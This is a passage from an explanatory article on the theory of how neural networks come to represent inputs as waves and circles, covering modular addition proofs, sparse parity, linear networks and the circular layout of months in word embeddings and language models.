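The theory also suggests that starting the output layer at zero should speed up learning, because random starting weights in that layer make the early error signal partly noise. Starting at zero did speed up learning for moduli 41, 89 and 127. In deeper networks with little data, learning was up to ten times faster. These results are better evidence for the theory than its derivation of the waves, because researchers already knew about the waves.

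All six results concern networks with two layers of weights, although some of the papers also discuss deeper ones. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

| Result | Width | Activation | Training data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | At least 4(p − 1) neurons for addition | Square | All pairs | Not specified, since the theorem is about the best network |
| Kunin and colleagues, on addition | At least 3p neurons | Square | All pairs | Close to zero |
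| He and colleagues | Large | Mainly square | All pairs | Small |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations* | Large, for correct answers | Square | All pairs | Random directions, small scores |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Exponential in the sequence length | Polynomial | All sequences | Close to zero |
| Tian | Large but finite | Square, for the list of peaks | About M log M pairs | Random |

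None of these results covers the modulus-113 transformer, which used attention and ReLU and was trained on 30% of the pairs. So nobody has derived the whole learned algorithm from training, even for the best-understood trained network.

### Tasks without a group

Some of the theory also applies to tasks that don't involve combining group elements. In sparse parity, the answer depends on only k of the n inputs. Morwani and colleagues proved that every neuron in a maximum-margin network for this task ignores the irrelevant inputs and gives the k relevant ones weights of equal size. The proof uses an activation function chosen to suit the task, xᵏ, which builds the number of relevant inputs into the network's design.

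Kunin and colleagues' theory has a wider reach. It applies to three kinds of network that theorists had already studied separately:

- **Diagonal linear networks**, in which each input has its own pair of weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that their two-step procedure matches real training exactly as the starting weights shrink to zero.
- **Fully connected linear networks**, which learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first. The procedure reproduces this, but its general formula for the order and timing is still a conjecture.
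- **Attention without a softmax**, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each head learns one principal component, a direction along which the inputs vary a lot, beginning with the direction of greatest variation.

In all these cases, as in modular addition, a network with tiny starting weights learns features one by one, usually beginning with the most useful. This is good evidence that a theory can carry over between tasks even though the features differ. However, the ideas mostly came from linear networks, and Kunin and colleagues applied them to modular addition, so the known task was a test of a more general theory rather than its source.

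Kunin and colleagues have no general proof that their procedure matches training, and real loss curves often don't look like staircases. They suggest that a smooth curve could still consist of many small steps.

It is also unclear how much the details of training matter. Mallinar and colleagues trained kernel machines without gradient descent, and these learned the Fourier algorithm, so gradient descent can't fully explain why the waves appear. The symmetry of the task may explain much of it, since shifting one input shifts the answer by the same amount.

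### Months from word counts

Language models arrange the months in a circle, although they are trained mainly to predict text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

Karkada and colleagues proved what follows from this for word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur together. These models in effect build a table with an entry for every pair of words i and j, approximately

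M(i, j) = log(P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)))

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together and P(i) · P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. The word vectors capture the strongest patterns in this table.

The four seasons make a simple example. Suppose the entry is 2 for a season paired with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. The model needs vectors whose products give these numbers, and two coordinates are enough:

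| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0) |
| Spring | (0, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0) |
| Autumn | (0, −1) |

For instance, winter and spring give 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, as required. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although no one built that cycle into the model. This happens because the table has the same pattern of shifted rows that Mallinar and colleagues found in their kernel machines, and such tables can be written as sums of waves.

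For months, the theory also predicts how strong each wave should be. If the tendency to occur together falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by σ, then the wave that goes round n times a year has amplitude

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

The once-a-year wave is the strongest and produces the circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. With suitable changes, the theory also accounts for historical years, which form an open curve, and for the positions of US states on a map.

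Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrence counts between pairs of months. The circle still appeared in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions (they left out "May" in this test). Many other words are seasonal too, so "ski" occurs more often with "December" and "beach" with "August", and the months' co-occurrence with these words preserves the circle. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore doesn't depend on direct links between months, though someone who knew only the basic theory might have expected it to.

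The proof covers word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match those found in the models. Large models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, "May" is both a month and a common verb, and when the prompt makes clear that the month is meant, the circle of months in a language model gets rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues can't yet explain this or the shapes that models use for hierarchies of concepts.

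### What the theory can't yet predict

Waves thus arise from a symmetry in both cases. In modular addition, the symmetry is in the rule that links inputs to answers, whereas for months it is in the text, so the circle would form even if no one ever asked the model to add months. This helps explain why a language model can contain a neat circle that it barely uses.

Predicting a model's representation isn't enough to predict its algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but uses ordinary addition to answer questions about them. No theorem predicts that the model will use ordinary addition, which layer the addition happens in, how many neurons are involved, or when in training the model learns to do it.

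Numbers would be a natural next test of the theory. Language models represent them with waves of periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whereas the formula for months makes faster waves steadily weaker. Co-occurrence counts could still produce the short waves if numbers that are ten apart, or both round, appear together unusually often. Karkada and colleagues concentrated on time and space and did not test this, but the necessary counts are easy to collect.

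Deriving the adding algorithm itself would be much harder. The theorems about modular addition start from a complete table of inputs and answers, and the theory of months starts from counts of word pairs. To predict how a language model adds, theorists would need a comparably exact description of the sums, dates and prices in its training text, and a theory of how a network's many layers learn together. Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory of deep learning will emerge, but they concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.
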